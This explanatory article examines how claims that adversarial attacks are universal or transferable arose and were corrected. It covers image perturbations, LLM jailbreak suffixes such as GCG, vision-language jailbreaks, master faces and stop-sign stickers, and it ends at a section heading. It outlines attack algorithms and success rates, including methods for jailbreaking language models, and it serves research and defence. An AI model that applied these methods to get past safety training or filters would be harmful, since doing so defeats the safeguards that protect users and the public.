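# Claims of universal attacks in machine learning security: how they spread and how they were corrected

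## What does it mean to call an attack universal or transferable?

An attack on a machine learning model is a deliberate attempt to make the model fail, usually by tampering with its input. Researchers call an attack universal when one fixed alteration works on most inputs to a given model, and transferable when it succeeds against a model other than the one they built it on. Both properties make an attack easier to carry out, because a universal attack needs no new computation for each input and a transferable one needs no access to the inside of the target system. Reports of such attacks go back to 2013, at first against programs that label images and since 2023 against chatbots. Researchers use both words in several senses, and there is no settled official definition of either. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on AI (NIST, 2025) defines "adversarial example" and "jailbreak"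 in its glossary but has no entry for "universal" or "transferability".

### Attacks on images and attacks on chatbots

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. According to NIST, two groups showed in 2004 that adversarial examples exist for the simple spam filters of the time, and in 2013 two other groups independently found an effective way to make them using gradients. For an image, the gradient measures how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the model's score for the correct label, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the model's label changes. The total change can be too small for a person to notice.

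Chatbots run on large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models first on a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and then on example answers. Many developers add a stage in which people or other AI systems compare answers, and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests, such as one for help with a weapon. A preference-optimised model is one whose safety training included the comparison stage, using a method such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO). A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

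People write many jailbreaks by hand, as role-play or invented pretexts, and find others by automatic search. An adversarial suffix, which some authors call a trigger, is a string that such a search finds and an attacker appends to a request. It usually looks like gibberish. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Vision-language models (VLMs) take images as well as text and answer in text, so an attacker can put the jailbreak in an image.

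Computing gradients requires white-box access, meaning full access to the model's internals. Anyone can have this for an open-weight model, because its developer has published the parameters. Most commercial chatbots allow only black-box access, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. An attacker can instead build the attack on a source model (also called a surrogate) whose internals are accessible, then try it on the target model. The attack transfers if it also works on the target. Whether transfer matters depends on the threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker who already has the target's parameters doesn't need transfer.

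The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts counted as successes under a stated scoring rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) identifies three things every ASR depends on: a set of harmful requests, a judge that decides whether each reply is a success, and a rule for combining results, such as one try per request or the best of many. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a program that searches the reply for certain phrases. Changing the requests, the judge or the rule changes the ASR, even when the attack and the model stay the same. The corresponding measure for attacks on image classifiers is the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack. Some papers count only images that already fooled the source model, which yields a different figure for the same experiment.

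### One alteration for most inputs

For images the definition of universality is exact. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, write μ for the distribution of natural images, k(x) for the label that a classifier gives to image x, and v for the perturbation, a fixed pattern of changes that the attacker adds to every image pixel by pixel. The pattern v is universal if

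‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ, and

Pr[ k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn at random from μ.

The norm ‖v‖ₚ measures how large the pattern is, and ξ (xi) is the cap on that size. When p = ∞, the norm is the largest change to any pixel value. In that case, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set ξ = 10 on images whose largest pixel value averages about 250. δ (delta) is the share of images on which the attack may fail, so at δ = 0.2 the pattern has to change the label of at least 80% of images. A change to any other label counts.

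A universal perturbation must meet a much stronger requirement than an ordinary adversarial example, because the attacker chooses v before seeing the image and the same v has to work on most images. In an ordinary attack, the attacker sees the image first and then computes a perturbation for it, so almost every image has some perturbation of its own.

A text version follows from the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues. Let D be a distribution of harmful requests P, let L be the language model, and let J be the judge, which returns 1 if the reply is a success and 0 if it is not. A fixed suffix s is universal if

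Pr[ J( L(P + s); P ) = 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ, for P drawn at random from D,

where P + s is the request with the suffix attached. A limit on the suffix's length, commonly 20 tokens, takes the place of ξ, though a short string of gibberish is hardly invisible.

The two formulas differ in three ways. A program can check whether a label changed, but deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgement. Language models also commonly choose words partly at random, so the text formula's probability covers replies as well as requests. Finally, the image formula compares each output with the output for the unaltered image, and the text formula has no such baseline. A model that answers some harmful requests without an attack therefore scores above zero even if the suffix has no effect. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) corrects for this by reporting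 ΔASR, the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, with negative values set to zero.

Authors differ on how small δ must be, and most give no number. Zou and colleagues aimed for a suffix that works for any request the user chooses. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, define universality as success on all possible inputs, but then apply the word more loosely to images that elicit a diverse range of harmful replies from a model. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* uses consistent success across "a wide variety of harmful queries" as the criterion.

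*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic, counts an attack as universal if it gets detailed and specific answers to the vast majority of queries in one specific domain. They tested for this with ten fixed questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their definition covers a narrower range of requests than the others but sets a stricter standard for the answers. It fits their threat model, a non-expert who needs correct help at many steps in a row. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, speaking for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, similarly distinguishes a method that consistently extracts accurate harmful information from a single case of a chatbot saying something toxic.

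In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) treat universality as a score instead of setting a threshold. They built 1,200 GCG suffixes on a small Google model, Gemma2-2B-it, each against a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. With δ at 0.2, none would count as universal, but it is still remarkable that a suffix fitted to one request can work on several hundred others.

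### Three further claims under the same word

So far, the model has stayed fixed and only the input has varied. People also call an attack "universal" when it works on many models, works in real conditions, or keeps working after updates to the model. Each of these is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Success on many models is called transfer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues distinguished it from universality across inputs by calling it "cross-model universality", a term that has probably not made the distinction clearer. An attack can have either property without the other. Schaeffer and colleagues worked with more than 40 vision-language models and optimised images to jailbreak some of them. Each image worked across varied requests on every model it was optimised against, but hardly at all on other models unless they were near-copies of those. Conversely, an alteration computed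 for one photograph may fool several classifiers but be useless on any other photograph. Transfer holds between a source model and a target model, so a report of it means little unless it names both.

Real conditions can also make an attack fail. An attack on a camera has to survive changes of angle, distance and light. An attack on a commercial chatbot may have to get past filters and hidden instructions that the developer has added. In an automated test by Sharma and colleagues, their model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts on its own and more than 95% when separate classifiers screened its inputs and outputs. Meade and colleagues drew no conclusions from their results on OpenAI's closed models, both because of possible defences like these and because OpenAI might have patched the models without telling anyone. Attackers in practice also do not need a universal attack. NIST describes a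 commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

An attack can also lose most of its effect when the same model is trained further. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image against a VLM that had been trained for one pass through its data, and the image scored about 87.5% on their scale of harmful and useful replies. When training had continued to three passes through the same data, the same image scored about 40%, compared with roughly 30% with no attack.

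Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, went further and repeated the training itself. They trained three models from scratch on each of 25 collections of data, then gave two copies of each model the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on the resulting 150 models and selected the prompts that broke each model at least 90% of the time. Such a prompt also reached that rate on a copy that differed only in the order of its safety training in 75.0% of cases, compared with 60.9% on a model from a fresh run over the same data and 58.7% on a model trained on different data. The ranking of attacks was less stable. The best of 91 attack templates remained the best in 67% of pairs of models when only the order of safety training changed, and in 27% after a fresh run.

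These models are small, with one billion parameters each, and the effect may differ in commercial ones. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a sibling from a new training run. So a strong set of prompts stays mostly effective after retraining, although which attack is strongest often changes. Some models also never change, because a developer can patch a model that it hosts but not the copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

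### Some attack for every model, or one attack for every model

The most damaging confusion is between "every model has some attack that works on it" and "some attack works on every model". If each of three imaginary attacks works on only one of three imaginary models, and no two work on the same one, the first statement is true and the second is false.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
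| Attack 1 | works | fails | fails |
| Attack 2 | works | works | fails |
| Attack 3 | fails | fails | works |

Each column contains at least one "works", so every model has some attack that works on it. No row has "works" in every column, so no single attack works on every model. If somebody built attack 2 on model B, it transferred to model A, but it still isn't universal.

If W(a, m) means "attack a works on model m", the column claim is ∀m ∃a W(a, m) (every model has some attack that works on it), and the row claim is ∃a ∀m W(a, m) (some single attack works on every model). The row claim implies the column claim, but not vice versa. The order of "every" and "some" also distinguishes ordinary adversarial examples from universal ones, but there it applies to images instead of models.

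In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reports that it found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that works across a range of malicious requests "for a given model". Each system therefore had its own jailbreak that worked across a range of requests. The finding does not imply that a jailbreak for one system works on another, though readers can easily take it that way.

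A single model that withstands attack 1 is enough to refute the claim that attack 1 works on every model. The claim that every model is vulnerable to some attack is much harder to refute, because a team that finds no attack on model C may not have searched long enough.

Developers who think one string can get past every chatbot's safeguards will look for that string and block it, but those who think each model has its own weaknesses have to test each model, and test it again after retraining. A regulator also needs to know which view is right to judge whether a failure in one company's product is evidence about other companies' products.

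### Folk beliefs

A folk belief is a claim that a field commonly holds in a stronger form than the original evidence supports, though there is usually some truth to it. Meade and colleagues describe one when they write that the results of Zou and colleagues "led to the belief that these triggers are highly transferable across models". When they ran their own tests on 13 open models, they found that transfer was poor and inconsistent.

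That sentence gives three researchers' impression of their field, and they cite no survey of opinion. Other papers partly support it. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that their failures with images stood "in stark contrast" to the existing evidence of universal and transferable text jailbreaks. They treated such jailbreaks as broadly established, though they pointed readers to Meade and colleagues for a different view. In May 2026, *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, which examines whether defenders can exploit the transfer of jailbreaks from large models to small ones, still stated without qualification that "jailbreak prompts are transferable across language models". This is true of some prompts and some models, but the evidence does not support it as a claim about jailbreak prompts in general.

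## Do adversarial images fool models they were not built for?

Many adversarial images fool models they were not built for, but the share varies from about 1% to nearly 99%, depending on the two models, the attack method and how large a change the attacker allows. The belief that these images routinely transfer between models dates from experiments between 2013 and 2016, several of which used small models that read handwritten digits. Retests on more varied models and on commercial services found much weaker transfer. Newer attack methods transfer better, though still less reliably than first believed, so conclusions that were accurate for attacks in 2018 may be wrong for those in 2026.

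### Handwritten digits

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that neural networks have adversarial examples and that these also fool other networks. They called the examples "somewhat universal", meaning that they transfer between networks, since they computed a separate alteration for each image.

All their transfer figures come from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They trained six models on it, searched for the smallest changes that made each model misread every training image, and showed the altered images to the other five. None of the six was a convolutional network, the design that had just become standard for photographs, and they had only informal first impressions of transfer between networks of that kind.

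Error rates on models the images were not built for ranged from 2% to 87%. Only three of the 30 pairings exceeded 50%. In all three, both models were linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, and they differed only in how strongly training had kept their weights small. Between the two networks with two hidden layers each, the error was 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Some of the figures hardly count as transfer. For example, one linear model misclassified 21.2% of the training images without any attack and 21.1% of the images built on one of the deeper networks.

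Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised that adversarial images transferred between models with no training data in common. They split the 60,000 training images into halves and trained networks on each half. Test images altered to fool a network trained on one half also fooled a network trained on the other 5–8% of the time. The networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images, and random noise of the same size raised that only slightly, so the effect was real but small. When the researchers enlarged the changes by about two-thirds, the rate rose to 22–50%, while noise of that size still caused less than 3% error. In their list of findings, they wrote that "a relatively large fraction" of examples transfers across training sets, which fits the results for the enlarged changes much better than those for the original ones.

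A year later the description had already broadened. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wrote in their introduction that in many cases "a wide variety of models" with different designs and training data misclassify the same example. Their own main contribution was a much cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It produces the altered image in a single step:

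x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J a measure of how wrong the model is. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient ∇ₓJ. With ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, a maxout network (a type of neural network) misclassified 89.4% of the digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether different models make the same mistake on an adversarial image. They made adversarial images using a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models. On images that both models misread, a linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3%. Choosing randomly among the nine wrong digits would produce a match about 11% of the time. Goodfellow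 and colleagues argued that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, an explanation that later researchers debated.

Another experiment used twelve maxout networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Images built on one of the twelve gave the group as a whole an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for images built on all twelve together. The attack transferred almost completely between these similar networks, though ε, the limit on how much each pixel could change, was very large.

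Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used transfer to attack services whose internals they could not see. They sent a service several hundred inputs, trained a source model on its answers, built adversarial examples on that model and sent these to the service. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96% and 89% of them, respectively. However, the hosted models read MNIST digits too, and the researchers had supplied the training data. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) attributes the surge of interest in transfer to its usefulness for such black-box attacks.

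### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

Photographs are a harder test than digits. The usual collection is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 labels, including many breeds of dog. With so many labels it matters what the attacker wants. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose, for instance "ostrich" for a picture of a bus. (The word refers to the label and has nothing to do with the target model.)

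*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu et al., 2016) tested two kinds of adversarial images on large ImageNet models. Untargeted images, which are meant to cause any wrong label, transferred well between models. Targeted images are meant to cause a specific wrong label, and when they were built with the methods of the time, other models usually did not assign them that label.

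Their remedy was to build each image on several source models at once. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, gives the method as a minimisation over the altered image x′:

minimise −log( α₁J₁(x′, l′) + … + αₖJₖ(x′, l′) ) + λ‖x′ − x‖

In this formula Jᵢ is the probability that source model i assigns to the chosen label l′, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The first term falls as the models' combined confidence in the chosen label rises. The second term penalises large changes to the image, and λ sets the balance between the two. An image that must fool several models at once is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. Models outside the group often gave such images the chosen label too. The images also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service to which Liu and colleagues had only black-box access.

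### One pattern for many photographs and several networks

All the attacks so far compute a new alteration for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted a single pattern v that changes the label of most photographs, and then tried it on other networks. Their algorithm works on one network at a time:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training images. The main experiments used 10,000 images, about ten for each label.
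2. Take an image and add v. If its label has already changed, go on to the next image.
3. If the label has not changed, compute the smallest further change that carries the image across the boundary to another label, and add this change to v.
4. If v is now larger than the limit ξ, replace it with the nearest pattern within the limit. Under a limit of 10 on the change to any pixel value, this means cutting every value in v back to between −10 and 10.
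5. At the end of each pass through the images, count how many labels v changes. Stop when the share reaches 1 − δ, and otherwise start another pass.

Adjusting the pattern for one image can undo its effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm may need several passes through the images. A pattern built from only 500 images, one for every two labels, still fooled the network GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new photographs.

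The algorithm uses only one network to compute a pattern, so any transfer to other networks is a by-product. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern for each of six networks and tested every pattern on all six, with 50,000 photographs they had not used to compute the patterns. The table gives each pattern's fooling rate on the network it was computed for, and its lowest and highest rates on the other five.

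| Source network | On itself | Lowest on another network | Highest on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 71.8% (CaffeNet) |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 74.0% (VGG-F) |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% (VGG-16) | 46.2% (VGG-F) |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% (CaffeNet) | 73.1% (VGG-19) |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% (GoogLeNet) | 73.5% (VGG-16) |
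| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% (VGG-19) | 50.5% (GoogLeNet) |

Across the 30 pairings of different networks, a pattern built for one network changes 52% of labels on the other on average, and in 17 pairings it changes fewer than half. The highest rates are between closely related networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in depth, and CaffeNet and VGG-F are both eight-layer networks of similar design. At δ = 0.2, a pattern must change 80% of labels to count as universal. No pattern reaches that level on another network, and three of the six fall just short even on the network they were built for.

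A faint fixed pattern computed without GoogLeNet changes that network's answer on about half of all photographs, which is still remarkable. The paper's list of contributions calls such patterns "doubly universal", across images and network designs, but its results section calls them doubly universal only "to some extent". The table supports the second description. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also concluded that a pattern from VGG-19 would probably fool an unknown network. This is fair for the five networks they tried, where the pattern had fooling rates of 54–74%. But all five were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and an unknown network may differ in design and training data.

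The scoring was also lenient. Any change of label counted as a success, even from one breed of terrier to another. Photographs that the network had mislabelled from the start counted too.

### Retests on more networks and on commercial services

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet models, testing all 306 pairings of a source with a different target. Images built on VGG networks transferred widely, while images built on other networks mostly worked only on models of the same family. The six-network table above hints at this pattern, since VGG-16 and VGG-19 are the only sources that exceed 50% on every other network. A researcher who used a VGG network as the source would therefore have judged transfer to be much more effective than one who used a ResNet.

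These were all models that researchers could download. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested four commercial services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They varied the attack algorithm and the source model's design, depth and training, which gave 180 settings. They applied each setting to 200 photographs, producing 36,000 adversarial images to test object recognition. They also tested gender recognition on the three services that offered it.

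Success is harder to define on a commercial service than in a laboratory, because the services return several labels, each with a confidence score, and their vocabularies differ from ImageNet's. For a picture of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "sports" and "sphere" with more confidence than "baseball". Mao and colleagues therefore reviewed the labels returned for the original photographs and listed by hand which ones to accept for each of ten kinds of object. They counted an attack as a success if no accepted label had a confidence score above 50% for Google and Amazon, or above 10% for Alibaba and Baidu.

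The misclassification rate, averaged over all settings with ResNet source models, was 23% on Google, 19% on Baidu, 7% on Amazon and 6% on Alibaba. These rates include any photographs that a service would have got wrong without an attack, so the effect of the attacks was probably somewhat smaller. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the companies by these numbers, because the choice of objects and the hand-made lists affect the rates.

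The 180 settings included universal patterns made with the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Mao and colleagues fitted a regression to their results. It gives these patterns a success rate of about 24% on Google, 20% on Baidu and 7% on each of the other two when the source model was trained from scratch on ordinary data. These rates are far below the 39–74% between laboratory networks.

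It is also far below the 96% and 89% that Papernot and colleagues obtained against Amazon and Google in 2016. Both results can be right, because the experiments have little in common except that each could be called "an attack on Google's model". The 2016 targets were small digit classifiers hosted by the companies and trained on the researchers' own data, and the researchers had trained a source model on each one's answers. The 2022 targets were the companies' own products, of unknown design and trained on data that no outsider had seen, and the source models were not trained on their answers.

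Mao and colleagues then checked six conclusions from earlier laboratory work against their results.

| Conclusion from the laboratory | Result on the commercial services | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks such as FGSM transfer at least as well as attacks that repeat many small steps | One-step attacks did better | Yes |
| Untargeted attacks transfer easily and targeted ones almost never | Both succeeded at a low but statistically significant rate | In part |
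| A larger limit on the change to any one pixel increases transfer | The overall size of the change, taken over all pixels, mattered far more | In part |
| Simpler source models work better | A network of the right depth could beat both simpler and deeper ones | No |
| VGG networks are the best sources | No design was best | No |
| Transfer improves when the wrong label's raw score on the source model is further ahead of the runner-up's | Often it did not, and the gap in probabilities was a better guide | No |

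Only one of the six claims held up fully. Surprisingly, a more thorough attack transfers less well to other models, because its many small steps fit the alteration closely to the source model.

Mao and colleagues attribute the conclusion about targeted attacks to Liu and colleagues and present their own successes as contradicting it, but this misstates the original claim. Liu and colleagues applied it only to methods that existed before theirs, and went on to show that images built on several models do transfer with their chosen labels.

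Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, objected that most earlier tests had used convolutional networks both to make the adversarial images and as the targets. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. A vision transformer, a newer design, cuts the image into square patches and relates every patch to every other. Yu and colleagues tested 12 attack methods against 18 models, which included both designs. The models also included spiking networks, whose units pass on discrete pulses, and dynamic networks, which first process a shrunken copy of the image and then, if necessary, selected parts of it.

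The next table shows results for images built on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. PGD, the standard basic attack, repeats FGSM in small steps and cuts the total change back to the limit after each one. The last column gives the most successful of the nine methods that Yu and colleagues applied to ResNet-50. Most of the nine alter either the image or the gradient calculation during the attack to make the final image less specific to ResNet-50.

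| Target model | Design | PGD | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | convolutional | 49.0% | 92.9% |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 40.9% | 91.5% |
| Inception-v3 | convolutional | 12.2% | 55.6% |
| SNN-Res34 | spiking | 53.8% | 79.3% |
| DyNN-R50/96 | dynamic | 7.7% | 23.7% |
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 3.8% | 21.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 1.0% | 4.8% |

The same PGD images fool the spiking network half of the time and another model 1% of the time. The spiking network's high rate is less surprising because the network was converted from a convolutional one.

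The best method also depended on the target model. When the images were made using ResNet-50, the LinBP method beat SGM on convolutional and spiking networks but lost to it on transformers. Anyone who ranks attacks using only convolutional networks may therefore recommend the wrong one. Targeted attacks rarely transferred, with success rates near zero for most models and methods.

When calculating the fooling rate, Yu and colleagues count only images that already fooled the source model, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count all images. The survey by Gu and colleagues gives both definitions. The choice makes little difference here because PGD fooled ResNet-50 on every image. It would matter more for the universal patterns, which left the source network's answer unchanged on 6–22% of photographs.

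In a stricter test in 2023, Yu and colleagues counted the images that fooled all 18 models. When the images were built on ResNet-50, no attack method succeeded with more than 1.22% of them. The highest rate for any source model was 5.56%, for images built on a vision transformer with a method that randomly resizes and pads the image during the attack. They conclude in the abstract that no single adversarial example transfers to all popular models, but their own table contradicts this, because 5.56% of 5,000 photographs is about 280 images that fooled all 18.

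### Speech and faces

In speech recognition the attacker usually wants a particular transcript, so the attack is targeted, and there are vastly more possible sentences than ImageNet labels. Abdullah and colleagues found that transfer failed even between speech recognisers that differed only in their random seed. The twelve digit networks of Goodfellow and colleagues also differed only in their seeds, but transfer between them was nearly complete. The comparison is imperfect because the digit attack was untargeted and its changes were large. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a transfer rate measured on images applies to audio.

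In one case from face recognition, universality and transfer did not occur together. A master face is an artificial portrait that a recognition system accepts as a match for many different people, so an impostor could try it without knowing what any of them looks like. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) reported that fewer than ten master faces covered more than 40% of the identities in a standard collection, on three leading recognition systems.

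*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks and Its Relation to the Capacity of Face Representations* (Terhörst et al., 2022) repeated the experiment with six more modern systems and much larger collections of faces. Master faces tested on a system other than the one used to make them did about as well as an impostor presenting their own face. The original claim, that master faces can match many people on one system, may well stand. But a handful of portraits could open any phone only if they also worked on other systems, and the retest found practically no such transfer.

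### Defended models and the attacks of 2026

Most of these retests lowered the estimate of transfer. But Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that earlier work had "severely underestimated" transfer to defended models, which are trained or otherwise modified to resist adversarial examples. Earlier researchers had attacked these models with images built on undefended ones. Fenaux and colleagues also built images on defended models, and ran nine attacks across 181 models in all.

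The table shows the average increase, in percentage points, in the target models' error across the nine attacks. CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small photographs, each given one of ten labels. In each case, the defended source model is moderately robust.

| Source model | Target models | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| undefended | undefended | 71.4 | 33.2 |
| defended | undefended | 20.9 | 8.2 |
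| undefended | defended | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| defended | defended | 9.0 | 4.2 |

Defended source models work better than undefended ones against defended targets. Fenaux and colleagues calculate that an attacker who can choose the source model is 3.73 times as effective on CIFAR-10, and 2.15 times as effective on ImageNet, as one who has to use undefended sources. The earlier tests were flawed because they relied on undefended sources, which matters to anyone who relies on such a defence.

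The multiples are large mainly because the starting figures are small. On ImageNet, the defended models mislabelled 28.3% of photographs with no attack and about 36% under the strongest attacks. The argument also doesn't extend to undefended models, which were fooled much less often by images built on defended models than by images built on the usual ones. So researchers did underestimate transfer, but only to defended models, which are still much harder to fool than undefended ones.

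The digit experiments contained an early hint of the same asymmetry. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained one of their networks on adversarial examples to make it more resistant to them. This network misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial images built on the ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those built on the resistant one.

Improvements in the attacks are a more serious challenge to the sceptics. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under the same conditions. They used 1,000 photographs and built most of the adversarial images on ResNet-50. They tested these images on convolutional networks, transformers and five defences.

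The basic iterative attack, I-FGSM, transferred poorly, as the results of Yu and colleagues would suggest. It fooled ResNet-50, the network the images were built for, on 99.6% of images, but fooled a vision transformer on only 7.5%. One-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images, but it fooled every other undefended network more often than I-FGSM did. One-step attacks had also done better on the commercial services.

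The best method, OPS, fooled the same transformer on 90.6% of images and each of the other six undefended targets on more than 95%. It applies many transformations and random disturbances during the attack and combines the resulting gradients, which keeps the alteration from fitting ResNet-50 too closely.

These rates also allow a rough comparison with the test on all 18 models. OPS failed on 9.4% of images for the vision transformer and on 0.2% to 4.7% for each of the other seven undefended networks, including ResNet-50. The eight failure rates add up to 24.8%, so at least 75% of the images must have fooled all eight networks. The best figure in 2023 was 5.56%, on a longer and more varied list of models but with the same limit on the size of the change. The finding that almost no image fools every model is out of date for ordinary convolutional networks and transformers.

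That limit is 16 steps on the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, or about 6% of the range. Fenaux and colleagues allowed only 4 steps on ImageNet. OPS, one of their nine attacks, was still strong under the smaller limit and raised the error of undefended models from 24% to 68%. But when it was built on undefended source models, it raised the error of defended models by less than 4 percentage points.

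One of the benchmark's five defences is a model trained on adversarial examples, which mislabelled roughly 40–50% of images under nearly every untargeted attack, weak or strong. Most of that figure is probably the model's ordinary error, since Wang and colleagues count every mislabelled image as a successful attack. Targeted attacks give a clearer picture, because a model rarely picks the attacker's chosen label by accident. The best targeted method overall reached 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on the vision transformer, but 0.2% on the adversarially trained model. OPS was the one exception, with 45.2% on that model but only 13.0% on the vision transformer.

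Wang and colleagues also found that several newer methods do worse than VMI-FGSM, an older one. They attribute this to unfair comparisons. Some researchers had left strong competitors out of their tests, and others had tested images stored only as high-precision numbers in memory. An attacker has to save the image as an ordinary file, which rounds those numbers and can weaken a delicate alteration. The benchmark's targets include no commercial services, so it remains unknown how far the new methods would raise the 6–23% that Mao and colleagues measured in 2022.

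## Do altered stop signs fool real cars?

Altered stop signs have rarely fooled real cars in researchers' tests. In 2017, stickers on a stop sign caused two small laboratory classifiers to misclassify it as a speed limit sign, and the method soon became widely known as a way to fool self-driving cars. When researchers later tried similar attacks on four commercial cars, only 2 of 30 combinations worked. Attacks that make a car detect a sign that isn't there have worked much more often.

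Any attack on a camera has to work despite changes in angle, distance and light. Attacks on road signs face two more difficulties, because the attacker can alter the sign but not its background, and printing distorts the colours.

### What the stickers fooled

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked two classifiers they had built. They trained LISA-CNN, a small convolutional network, on the 17 most common signs in a collection of US road signs, and it labelled 91% of its test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on a German collection after replacing its stop signs with American ones, and it labelled 95.7% correctly.

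Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), needs white-box access. It starts from photographs of a sign at different distances and angles, adds copies with altered cropping and brightness, and searches for one pattern that produces the attacker's chosen label on average across all the images. A mask confines the pattern to part of the sign, such as patches that look like graffiti. The search also penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

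Eykholt and colleagues photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60° off centre, although beyond 20 feet they tested only from straight ahead. They also filmed some of the signs with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. They counted an attack as a success only if the classifier read the unaltered sign correctly and labelled the altered one as the speed limit sign they had chosen.

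| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Still photographs | Frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The 100% for still photographs means 15 out of 15. Four of the graffiti stickers' five failures came at 5 feet, the closest distance.

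The researchers cropped every image to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they instead cropped images of the sign with black and white stickers more or less at random, LISA-CNN still gave the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time and any wrong label 90% of the time. For GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 60% and 100%. So the attack didn't depend on perfect cropping, at least on these two models.

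They acknowledged most of the limits, writing that attacks on systems that must first find the sign were outside the paper's scope and that black-box attacks remained an open question. But they also wrote that high success in both kinds of test would make the attack likely to succeed in conditions that cars commonly meet. Their experiments don't support that conclusion, because none of them tested a car's own recognition system.

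### The dispute of 2017

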